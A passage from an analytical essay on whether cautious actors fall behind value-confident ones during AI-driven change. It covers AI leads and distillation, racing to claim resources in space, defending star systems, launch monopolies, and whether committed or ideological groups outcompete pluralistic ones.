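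He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Those behind can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI companies would also have strong reasons to help foreigners catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company with superhuman AI could make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany.

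To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made its own citizens richer. The country would accept lower output in return for a larger share of world output. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, eventually producing more than 99% of world output, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

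This condition favours some actors over others. A country that leads in AI but trades freely and values its neighbours' prosperity would probably let others catch up. Davidson thinks a small group might make the effort if it seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that a coalition of the United States and its allies would extend the current controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a coalition might include many cautious actors, so they could gain from this kind of growth as well as lose from it.

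Members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this may prefer a rule against leaving people behind. Davidson thinks a single country's government could overcome the problem by stopping its own regions from breaking away. Davidson also thinks a shared ideology could overcome it, because members would not expect another cause to split them. This gives value-confident actors an advantage over a loose alliance of the undecided.

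### When the leader runs out of room

Even a 99% share may not last. When the leader has invented nearly everything and used all the resources it owns, it stops growing, and the laggard can catch up. Suppose that in the first example both countries have the same ceiling, and the leader reaches it 0.01 years before T. The leader would keep more than 90% of their combined output for about eleven months. The laggard would then catch up within a few weeks, by the end of the year.

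Davidson's second argument is that the leader could use those months to take unowned resources in space. With the energy of the rest of the solar system, it could permanently dwarf everyone who stayed on Earth. It would also be well placed to claim resources beyond the solar system.

If the leader produced 90% of world output, it could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources by claiming only its proportional share, 90% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything. Moving first might bring large advantages, but other countries would have strong reason to resist if they expected to be dominated afterwards. A cautious actor that falls behind can therefore still recover, as long as nobody has already divided up the unclaimed resources.

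### Would automation stop the leaks?

Some readers of the essay think technology would spread much less once AI did the research. Companies now learn from competitors by hiring their staff, reading their papers and taking apart their products, all at human speed. If a leading country made progress 100 times faster than people can, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary research, and a new machine would be obsolete before foreign engineers understood it. Spies would also have fewer people to bribe, and the leader might find it easier to stop AI systems from leaking secrets than to stop everyone in an industry.

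Those who expect technology to keep spreading reply that the laggards will have AI too. Copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Technology may also spread less through spying than through sales and publicity. According to Davidson, the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, made similar models much easier to build.

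The disagreement is largely about timing. If AI improves enormously in a few months and factories then multiply almost at once, the laggards' AI will be too weak to copy anything that matters. If AI progress slows while the industrial build-up still has years to run, the laggards can get equally good AI before the leader dominates industry.

Bottlenecks make the slower course more likely. ASML could refuse to help the leader without a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The leader might try to buy the company or build its own machines, but ASML accumulated its equipment over many years, and replacing it would probably take months even with far better engineers. Other countries could also stop selling the leader minerals, or sabotage its data centres. Even people who think a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world say this depends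 on nobody attacking or blockading it. The leader could also use its better AI to sabotage its rivals' research and prolong its lead.

A single company would be better at refusing trades that helped its rivals, but it would start with much less. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. It would end up with $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year. Davidson thought this route was plausible but unlikely, though he later raised his estimate of its likelihood because AI might be well beyond AGI by the time the company started building.

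### How long do AI leads last?

At least one important technology, AI, spreads quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025.

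The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once an older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

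These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the laggard may need longer than that to reach the leader's present position. If it were 8 points behind and improved by only 10 points a year, it would need almost ten months to gain the 8 points that the leader gained in seven.

American companies probably shorten their own lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China about six and a half months behind, although researchers would expect about 13 months from its computing power alone. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other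 countries' data centres. The lead is also short because American computing power is divided among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* estimates that even Google has only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, so a government that combined several companies' chips might open a much larger gap.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that copying can fully make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, and notes that the leaders could make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers. Some of this is already happening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to about nine months, from three to six. The American developer Anthropic argues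 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing both routes, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's own competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, however, wants to sell China more chips. Davidson expected this sort of conflict, in which companies profit from spreading the technology that gives their country its lead.

The effect of a seven-month lead depends on how fast economies grow. At today's growth rates, it would hardly affect any country's share of world output. In the illustrative table, it gives the leader a 60% share if economies double every year and 99% if they double every month. Measurements of AI models can't show which growth rate is more realistic, because that depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply. The lead may also lengthen as growth speeds up. Epoch expects that within a few years, companies with more computing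 power will be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

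## Does waiting forfeit the resources of space?

Davidson argues that a country could turn a brief lead on Earth into a permanent one by claiming resources in space, where nearly everything that anyone could ever own is. A cautious actor that leaves space alone for a while faces only a tiny loss if everyone else waits too, but it could lose almost everything if others go ahead and whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

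### If everyone waits

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so that even a probe travelling at the speed of light could never get to them. Stars also burn fuel that nobody is using. Both losses are extremely slow. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. The reachable part of the universe is roughly a sphere with a radius of 16 billion light-years, and its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. In proportion, the volume of a sphere shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable volume.

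By this rough calculation, a century's delay forfeits about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. The 10,000-year reflection that MacAskill imagined would forfeit about two parts in a million, and a million-year reflection about 0.02%. If value rises in proportion to resources, 10,000 years of thought would be worthwhile if it made the future even 0.001% better. The calculation leaves out the risk that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation still confined to one planet, which could easily matter more than the lost galaxies.

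### If only some wait

Anyone who could collect much of the Sun's energy would need little of it to launch probes. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies. His sources include "Eternity in six hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The Sun's output in an hour equals about two billion years of humanity's present energy use, but a swarm of solar panels that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect that much in six weeks.

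MacAskill then argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first allocation could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. If the rule were finders keepers, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would control nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

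Under finders keepers, how much an actor loses by a short delay depends on how far away the resources are. The table shows how far a probe falls behind a beam of light that leaves at the same moment. It ignores the expansion of the universe and the time the probe needs to speed up and slow down.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (90% = 1) | Lag over 4 light-years (nearest stars) | Over 100 light-years | Over 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda galaxy) |
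|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5 months | 11 years | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 4.7 | 15 days | 1 year | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 17 | 35 hours | 5 weeks | 2,500 years |
| 99.99% | 54 | 3.5 hours | 4 days | 250 years |

Suppose a value-confident actor launches probes at 99% of light speed and a cautious actor waits two years. The cautious actor loses every star within 100 light-years, because even light sent after the two-year wait could not overtake the probes in time. But it could wait 20,000 years before launching probes to the Andromeda galaxy at 99.99% of light speed and still get there about 5,000 years before its rival.

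A delay need not forfeit the distant galaxies, which hold most of the reachable resources, if later probes are faster. But if the rival's first probes already travel at the highest practical speed, nobody can overtake them at any distance, and nobody knows what that speed is. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, warns that at about 99.9% of light speed, hitting a single speck of dust could destroy a spacecraft, though a settler could send hundreds of uncrewed probes and accept some losses.

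A cautious actor could also launch at once and decide later. The spacecraft in MacAskill's essay carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base at the destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The spacecraft's owners could therefore claim a galaxy before deciding what to do with it. Like getting rich on Earth while deliberating, this would require the cautious actor to give up very little.

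But nobody can recall the probes after launch. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI able to stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or endangering the universe. This might mean delaying the launches until people have thought carefully about the rules and know what dangers the AI must guard against. The paper acknowledges that installing such a system would itself be a lock-in event.

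### Burning the prize to win it

A race to settle space could also be wasteful. Wei Dai, whose button game showed how a cautious player can lose without a fight, takes this idea from Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons". The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding animals while everyone bears the damage. In space, the shared resource is the unclaimed stars. A settler who burns more energy can send more probes or faster ones and take a larger share, so rivals have to burn more too.

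Dai illustrates this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If player A burns an amount a of its own resources and player B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

The first term is what A has left at home, and the second is its share of the new galaxy. As A burns more, the first term falls by one unit for each unit burned, and the second rises at the rate b/(a + b)². A stops when the loss and the gain are equal. Since the players are identical, a equals b, the rate becomes 1/(4a), and each burns 0.25. They split the new galaxy evenly and end with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had 1.

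Now suppose B is a power maximiser and burns its entire 0.5. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves A with about 0.59. B takes 71% of the new galaxy and ends with 0.71, less than the 0.75 it would have had in the ordinary race. An agent that only wanted as many resources as possible would not burn everything for a prize of this size. Doing so makes sense only if B values expansion for its own sake, or cares more about being ahead of A than about how much it owns.

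The result also depends on the size of the prize. The next table extends Dai's model to larger prizes. Its last column shows what happens if one player refuses to race and the other takes everything using almost no resources.

| Value of new territory (all current holdings = 1) | Each player burns | Each ends with | Loss compared with peaceful division | Share of everything left to a player that doesn't race |
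|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 0.5% |

When the prize is worth at least twice what the players already own, both use up everything they have competing for it. The power maximiser then has no advantage, since any sensible rival does the same. A cautious actor with people to look after might not be able to match it, but the difference is moderate. If the cautious actor starts with half the existing resources and keeps back a fifth of them, it still takes 44% of the new territory.

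Racing for a very large prize wastes only a small fraction of it, because the players can't use up more resources than they own. A player who stays out of the race forfeits nearly all of the prize. The waste could still add up if settlers used up each new galaxy's resources to reach the next.

### Is there any point in going faster?

One AI researcher disputes Dai's premise. He thinks a settler can use a very small fraction of its resources to send a huge number of probes at almost the highest possible speed, so using more would gain it practically nothing. He says he has not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

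The physics partly supports him. In the first table, each extra nine in the speed takes more than three times as much energy and removes nine-tenths of the probe's remaining lag behind light. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed brings a probe to a star 100 light-years away about a month sooner. That month hardly matters if ownership depends on who builds up defences over decades. It could matter a great deal if the first to land gets the whole system, but even then a settler that can reach 99.99% with an hour of sunlight does not need to burn its star.

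Dai concedes the point about speed but replies that a settler could use the energy to build more colony ships, or warships to escort them. Another participant doubts there would be time for this. By the time the first colony ships have slowed down and the colonists have begun to harvest their stars, the frontier may be far beyond them.

Their disagreement depends on how far probes can fly and how quickly colonies can use up stars. If probes can fly directly from the Milky Way to the farthest reachable galaxies, one round of launches, using few resources, settles most of the contest. But if their practical range is only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, settlement must proceed in hops, and every new colony has unclaimed targets within reach. The race then wastes more if colonies can use up stars quickly. Stars left to burn naturally release their energy over billions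 of years, too slowly to help much in a race, but Dai suggests that small black holes might convert a star's matter into energy much faster. Forethought also thinks the extent of the waste is unclear, but warns that in the worst case it could consume much of the future's value and favour the spread of power maximisers.

### Can a star system be held?

The first settler to arrive gains ownership only if it can keep out the second. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presents a case that it can, based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge considers a war between two civilisations that have each settled a whole galaxy and invented everything useful.

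The attacker has three weapons. Lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker aims them using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. It could hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but anything that moves at random could be almost anywhere by then. Projectiles travelling at nearly light speed can steer towards a target as they approach, but the defender has time to see them coming and can push them slightly off course with lasers, which takes far less energy than launching them did. Invasion fleets do worst because they have to slow down on arrival, and the exhaust would reveal their position for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the explanation that an invader can't count on finding anything at the destination to slow it down, so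 it must carry its braking fuel all the way. If braking uses nine kilograms of fuel for each kilogram that arrives, the attacker has to launch ten times the mass that arrives.

A prepared defender would break up its stars for fuel and spread its population across billions of moving habitats. It would also keep enough hidden weapons to retaliate. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it.

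This conclusion applies to mature civilisations in different galaxies and is weaker for neighbouring stars. The lag in the first table is also the longest warning a defender can get. At 99.9% of light speed, a defender would have up to 2,500 years' notice of a projectile from Andromeda, but only 35 hours' notice of one from the nearest star. Stone still thinks defence has the advantage between developed star systems, and guesses that an attacker would need about five times the defender's resources, perhaps twenty. By the threshold used earlier for defence on Earth, a ratio of five would make a system safe if it had more than 17% of the two sides' combined resources. It could hold off four neighbours as strong as itself attacking together, but not six.

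Stone expects the opposite just after settlers arrive. For perhaps twenty years they would have no large solar swarm and no protective clouds of debris, and fighting between spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker. He doubts that a first settler would have more than a few years' lead, so a cautious actor that reached a nearby star slightly late could still go to war over it. In a distant galaxy, the first settler might arrive thousands of years ahead and have ample time to build defences.

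The most efficient structures for collecting starlight may also be too large and fixed to dodge attacks, so a civilisation might have to give up much of its potential output to stay safe. No defence would help against a universe-destroying process such as vacuum decay. Stone is about 60% sure that dangers on this scale are real and would become inevitable if many independent civilisations spread through space. These are personal estimates about technologies that nobody has built. The arguments for defence are reasonable, but they don't justify much confidence that a star system taken this century would still have the same owner in a million years.

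### Who controls the way off Earth?

One actor might shut everyone else out of space long before anyone reaches another star. SpaceX, a private American company, already dominates rocket launches. According to the spaceflight blog Behind the Black, it launched 168 rockets in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried more than 70% of all payload. SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century* puts the launch cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $857 per kilogram, a tenth of that of China's Long March 2D. China is developing reusable rockets too, so the gap may not last.

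The US lead in launch capacity may first become much wider. In a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) announced in November, the researcher Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its much larger Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Space-based interceptors might also undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but hold back from using it.

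A launch monopoly matters most at the beginning, because factories in space could eventually build more factories from asteroids without rockets. Suppose one country puts 99 times as much equipment into space as everyone else. Its rivals are between six and seven doublings behind. If space industry doubles every year, they will reach the leader's present size in under seven years, but by then the leader will have grown by the same factor. They can catch up only if the leader runs out of material or sunlight before it claims the rest of the resources in space.

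Stone argues that this kind of lead would be most dangerous in the solar system. He estimates that if one actor started building a swarm of solar panels around the Sun for $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also place its panels closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. With that much control of the Sun's energy, it could stop others from launching interstellar probes. Stone guesses that competition on Earth determines about 70% of the long-run future, competition in the solar system 30%, and the race between the stars almost none. Readers of his post pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that anyone who had it would be unlikely to let a rival grow alone for a year.

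Law offers only limited protection. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports serious concern that the first nation to establish itself on the Moon could keep others away, even though the Outer Space Treaty forbids this. Governments may also be slow to restrain the companies they rely on. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares the concentration of launch capacity in one firm to the power of the old chartered trading companies and finds that once governments depend on a dominant provider, reform tends to come only after a damaging crisis.

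### The physical facts that matter

A short delay forfeits most of the universe only if the first probes are close to the fastest anyone will ever build and can hold what they reach. If later probes are much faster, a cautious actor can still overtake the first ones on the way to distant galaxies. If newly settled systems are easy to capture, arriving first is worth much less, but the advantage then passes to the strongest actor, who may not be the cautious one.

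We can calculate the energy needed to launch a probe from well-tested physics. How fast machines can copy themselves, and whether a colony can survive an attack, are open engineering questions, but a cautious actor doesn't have to answer them before deciding what to do this century. It loses almost nothing by leaving the stars alone for now, as long as nobody else is launching and it keeps the ability to launch soon after someone does. Losing access to orbit or to the Sun's energy would be much more serious, because it could no longer respond.

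## Do ideologically certain groups outcompete pluralistic ones?

Certainty about values may help a group compete indirectly, if it makes members work harder, stay longer and win more converts. If certainty is a handicap, value-confident actors will tend to fall behind while cautious ones deliberate. The natural comparison is with pluralistic groups, whose members disagree about what is worth wanting and tolerate one another's answers. Pluralistic groups aren't always cautious, but a society probably has to be fairly pluralistic to hold a long reflection.

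### Why demanding groups hold together

Any group that produces something for all its members has to deal with free riders, who enjoy the benefits without doing the work. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) uses this problem to explain why religions with strange rules and apparently wasteful prohibitions keep succeeding. A church can't easily tell who is free-riding, but it can require everyone to wear odd clothes or give up certain pleasures. These demands keep away people who are only half interested. Those who remain contribute more, and each benefits from the others' contributions.

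Suppose a community has 100 members, and each can give up 1 unit of welfare to produce 3, which everyone shares equally. If only half of them work, everyone receives 1.5, so the workers gain 0.5 overall and the free riders gain 1.5. The community then introduces a dress code. It reduces each worker's welfare by 0.5 but would reduce each free rider's by 4, because the free riders have careers and friends outside, so they leave. The remaining members now receive 3 each. After subtracting 1 for work and 0.5 for the dress code, they gain 1.5, three times as much as before, even though the dress code itself produces nothing.

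Iannaccone's model doesn't assume any special religious motive, so it should apply to communes too. Communes are a good test because they fail unless their members work for one another, as Sosis and Bressler (2003) note in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*. Older studies seem to support the theory. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, cite a study of 143 communes operating between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63% lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

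Bader and his co-authors doubted that religion itself was responsible. They traced 454 modern communes from a directory published in 1995 and found that 19% had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes again did better, as 86% survived, compared with 78% of the others. But religion had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for other differences between communes. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. Charging a fee to join or requiring members to share their income made no significant difference, although both should deter free riders.

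This doesn't refute Iannaccone. Only 233 communes had records complete enough for the full comparison, five years is a short time, and the directory left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which demand a lot of their members. Controlling for age may also hide some of religion's effect, if religion is why the older communes lasted so long. But the result suggests that a group's property and size can matter more than its creed.

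Even where commitment helps, more of it isn't always better. Thies's *The Success of American Communes* examined 281 communes founded between 1683 and 1937. Those that did more to induce commitment were more likely to succeed, but so were those that let members keep some private property. Strictness can also limit growth. McBride's *Why churches need free-riders* (2015) points out that people often contribute more after spending some time in a church, so a church that turns away everyone who isn't yet devoted loses future members.

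The surviving communes in Bader's sample averaged 21 members, so they are weak evidence about rivalry between great powers. And a dress code screens for commitment, which is different from certainty about values. A cautious organisation could require ten years of hard training and still expect its recruits to keep an open mind about what the future should look like.

### How large does a committed minority have to be?

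Conviction might also help a group spread its views. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone holds opinion B except for a few people who hold A and never change their minds. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion. If not, the listener adds it and holds both opinions for a while.

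In the model, a committed group converts everyone quickly if it makes up more than about 10% of the population, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of population size. Below that threshold, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a large society would practically never convert. The model assumes that people change their minds easily and that nobody is committed to the opposing view.

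A second paper, *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser et al., 2011), adds people committed to the majority view. If the two committed groups are the same size and each is below about 16% of the population, the majority view survives. The table shows some cases where the groups are of unequal size, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Share committed to the majority view | Share a committed minority needs to overturn it |
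|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 12.8% |
| 15% | 15.3% |

A majority therefore needs some members who can't be talked out of its view, but it doesn't need as many as its opponents have. If 10% of the population is committed to keeping a question open, it can hold off a group of 12% committed to one answer. A cautious actor can consistently be sure about how to decide the question while remaining unsure of the answer.

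Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on 194 volunteers in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both suggested a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

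In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6% of the volunteers were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up a quarter or more, at least 72% were. The largest share of confederates that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

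The experiment shows that a tipping point can exist, but the volunteers had no reason to care what anyone called the face, and they earned money by agreeing. Someone who thinks a rival creed is evil has much more reason to resist it. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, although in their model a bias towards the old convention raises the threshold only slightly. Other models give very different thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds from 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the share needed to change a consensus ranges from a small minority to almost half the population, depending on the assumptions.

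In both of Xie's models, the two opinions are equally easy to adopt, and the minority wins only because its members never give way. These results are therefore not evidence that any particular creed is persuasive. People might also adopt a convention without coming to value it, as they might learn the slogans of a regime they dislike, though their compliance could be enough for the regime.

### Why extremists beat moderates in some civil wars

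Extremist rebels have often been more successful than moderate ones. Walter (2017), in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, argues that an extreme ideology helps rebel leaders recruit fighters, keep them loyal, and convince supporters that the leaders won't become corrupt once in power. She uses these organisational advantages to explain the rise of radical Islamist groups in Muslim countries since 2003. The advantages in recruitment and loyalty are close to Iannaccone's point about churches, since a fighter who joins for the pay may leave for better pay.

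Walter expects extremist groups to have an advantage where several rebel groups compete, the rule of law is weak and the government is bad. Moderates may support extremists there for practical reasons, because the extremists fight better or seem less likely to steal. In *Why moderate Muslims come to support extremist groups*, Walter argues that moderates would lose this incentive if those conditions disappeared.

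So a value-confident faction could plausibly prevail in a collapsing country even if few people there shared its values. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to deliberate through a period of upheaval. But Walter compares rebels with other rebels, and the group that leads a rebellion may still lose to the government and its foreign allies. *Jihadi Rebels in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2018) compares jihadi groups with the Marxist rebels of the Cold War and stresses the great challenges the jihadis face.

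If an extreme ideology attracts good recruits, an ambitious leader has a reason to preach it even if he doesn't believe it. I doubt that a cautious group could safely copy this strategy, because preaching fanaticism attracts fanatics, who are likely to replace any leader they suspect of having doubts. A cautious group might do better to copy the organisation without the creed. Many militant sects run schools and clinics, and the Tamil Tigers, who were not religious, had at one time carried out more suicide attacks than any other organisation.

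### Growing by having children

A group can also grow without persuading or defeating anyone if its members have more children than other people. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish families, for example, are large, and economists have found that they tend to get larger as wages rise.

Such a group's growth depends on how many of its children stay. Suppose the rest of the population only replaces itself and women in the group have six children each. The group then multiplies by 2.4 each generation if 80% of the children stay, and by 1.5 if half do. If it starts at 1% of the population and a generation lasts 30 years, it would reach 10% in about 80 years in the first case and nearly 180 in the second.

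That growth is fast enough to matter during a century of reflection, but very slow compared with recent progress in AI. Having more people may also matter less once machines do most of the work, except where people still vote. But AI could speed up this kind of growth, because a movement could copy a loyal AI system thousands of times without the years it takes to raise children or the risk that they leave the movement.

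### What disagreement is good for

Pluralistic societies have competitive advantages too. People who are free to criticise their leaders can point out mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Scientists and entrepreneurs who are persecuted elsewhere may move to pluralistic countries. Lenders are more willing to trust a government whose courts can make it repay them. A pluralistic country can also ally with almost any other, which is harder for a regime whose doctrine condemns most of the world's beliefs.

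A group that openly intends to impose its doctrine on everybody also gives its neighbours a reason to combine against it even if they dislike one another, as the Western democracies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. Inside a group that accepts only one answer, a disagreement about tactics can turn into a charge of heresy, and people competing for the same job have a reason to make that charge. Stalin's purges removed many of the Soviet army's senior officers a few years before Germany invaded.

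It is harder to say whether pluralism makes states better at fighting wars. Some political scientists think democracies win more often than dictatorships, partly because leaders who have to face voters avoid wars they will probably lose. But this caution could produce a good record even if democracies were no stronger. Suppose two equally powerful countries each have ten chances to go to war, five with an 80% chance of victory and five with a 40% chance. If one fights only the five promising wars, it can expect to win 80% of them, while the other, which fights all ten, can expect to win 60%. Choosing wars well is an advantage, but it does not help a country that is attacked.

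The result also depends on how researchers count. A country with six victories, one defeat and three draws has won 86% of its wars excluding draws, and 60% including them. Researchers also have to decide how to classify a country that joins a war late, when it may already be clear which side is winning.

According to one theory of cooperation, generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders evolved together. Either trait alone can be a disadvantage, since generous people give to others who may not repay them, and hostile people get into fights and miss chances to trade. But people with both traits will take risks for their group in war, and the winning group can take the losers' land.

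Suppose that such people make up 60% of one group and 20% of an equally large group next door, and that they leave 10% fewer descendants than everyone else. If there is peace, their share of the combined population falls from 40% to 37.5% in one generation. If the first group instead drives out the second and fills its land, their share rises to about 57%. A trait that becomes less common within every group can therefore spread through war.

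We can infer little about modern states from this simple example. The people of a defeated country usually survive and go on having children there, and governments can conscript people who are neither generous nor hostile. Hostility is also more expensive when much of a country's wealth comes from trade. Even in the example, a group wins the war because its members are willing to fight for it, whatever the group believes, and the citizens of a tolerant country might fight very hard to keep it tolerant.

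### Certain about what?

Much of the case for pluralism is that it helps groups get the facts right. Officials who fear punishment for bad news may not report a failed harvest. Under Stalin, the Soviet authorities backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and persecuted biologists who disagreed with him. This is good evidence that dogmatism about how the world works is a handicap.

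The history of dogmatic regimes isn't evidence that certainty about values is a handicap, because those regimes were usually certain about facts as well. A company can be sure that it wants profit and still test every product before selling it, and a general can be devoted to his cause and still reward the scout who tells him that he is about to lose. Such value-confident actors could keep most of the benefits of free inquiry, as well as whatever benefits conviction brings, though we can't infer from that history how well they would do.

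The two usually go together because most doctrines make claims about the world, such as that one race is superior or that capitalism is about to collapse, and people who are allowed to question those claims will probably go on to question the doctrine's aims. A regime that wants to keep its values unchanged therefore has a reason to limit what its scientists and historians may ask, even if doing so weakens it.

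Some of the advantages of certainty may also come from beliefs about facts. Bader and colleagues describe a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that religious communes last longer than secular ones partly because their members expect to be rewarded after death. A secular commune has to make life better now, and its members can see if it doesn't. If the theory is right, the belief in a reward after death helps hold religious communes together partly because nobody can check it.

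The strongest ideological competitor might therefore be dogmatic only about what it can't test. It would fix whatever caused a failed harvest, for example. But a cautious actor would consider it a particularly bad winner, because nothing it observed later would give it a reason to reconsider its aims.

### What AI could change

AI could make that combination easier to achieve, and pluralistic societies would then lose several of their advantages. A dictator whose officials are too frightened to tell him the truth could learn that a policy was failing by asking an AI system, as long as he had trained it to be honest with him. He wouldn't need to allow independent newspapers or opposition parties. AI could also do the work of scientists who would rather live elsewhere, and of soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

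Fanatics would lose some of their advantages as well. With enough capable machines, neither a fanatical movement nor its cautious rival would need zealous volunteers, because a properly trained AI system will work hard without strict rules or religious rewards. I would guess that pluralistic societies have more to lose, since powerful countries have generally depended more on skilled people who were willing to work for them than on zealots. That guess assumes that AI can replace those people, including the ones who tell a ruler things he hasn't thought to ask about.

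If AI makes people much richer, the effect on strict groups could go either way. *Exporting Christianity*, which builds on Iannaccone's work, starts from the idea that strict churches limit their members' access to secular goods. In the paper, when those goods become more expensive, members of strict churches increase their participation more than members of lenient ones do. The same reasoning suggests that very cheap goods and entertainment would tempt members away from strict groups more than from lenient ones. But ultra-Orthodox communities became stricter as wages rose, so a group may respond to greater temptation by demanding more of its members.

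AI's effect on persuasion may be more important. In studies by Xie et al. and Centola et al., minorities win because their members never give up, which has always required people willing to repeat themselves indefinitely. Centola et al. mention China's 50 Cent Party, people given government incentives to join online discussions anonymously, celebrate national pride and distract others from their grievances. AI systems could do the same job without getting tired. To make up a quarter of an online community with 30,000 human members, a movement would need 10,000 accounts. Recruiting 10,000 people that persistent could take years, but automating the accounts mostly takes money and a way around the site's checks.

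A cautious majority could run automated accounts too. But in the model with two committed groups, the original majority loses its built-in protection once both groups exceed about 16% of the population, and opinion then follows the larger group. If both sides can add as many accounts as they can pay for, the debate becomes a spending contest. The cautious side might win, but it would learn very little from a discussion in which most participants could never change their minds.

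It would probably do better to make people prove they are human before they join, perhaps with the cryptographic methods Buterin favours, which needn't reveal who they are. A movement would then need real believers again. But the movement's AI systems could still talk to people privately, one at a time, and anyone they converted would pass the check.

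## What happened to states that held back against expansionist rivals?

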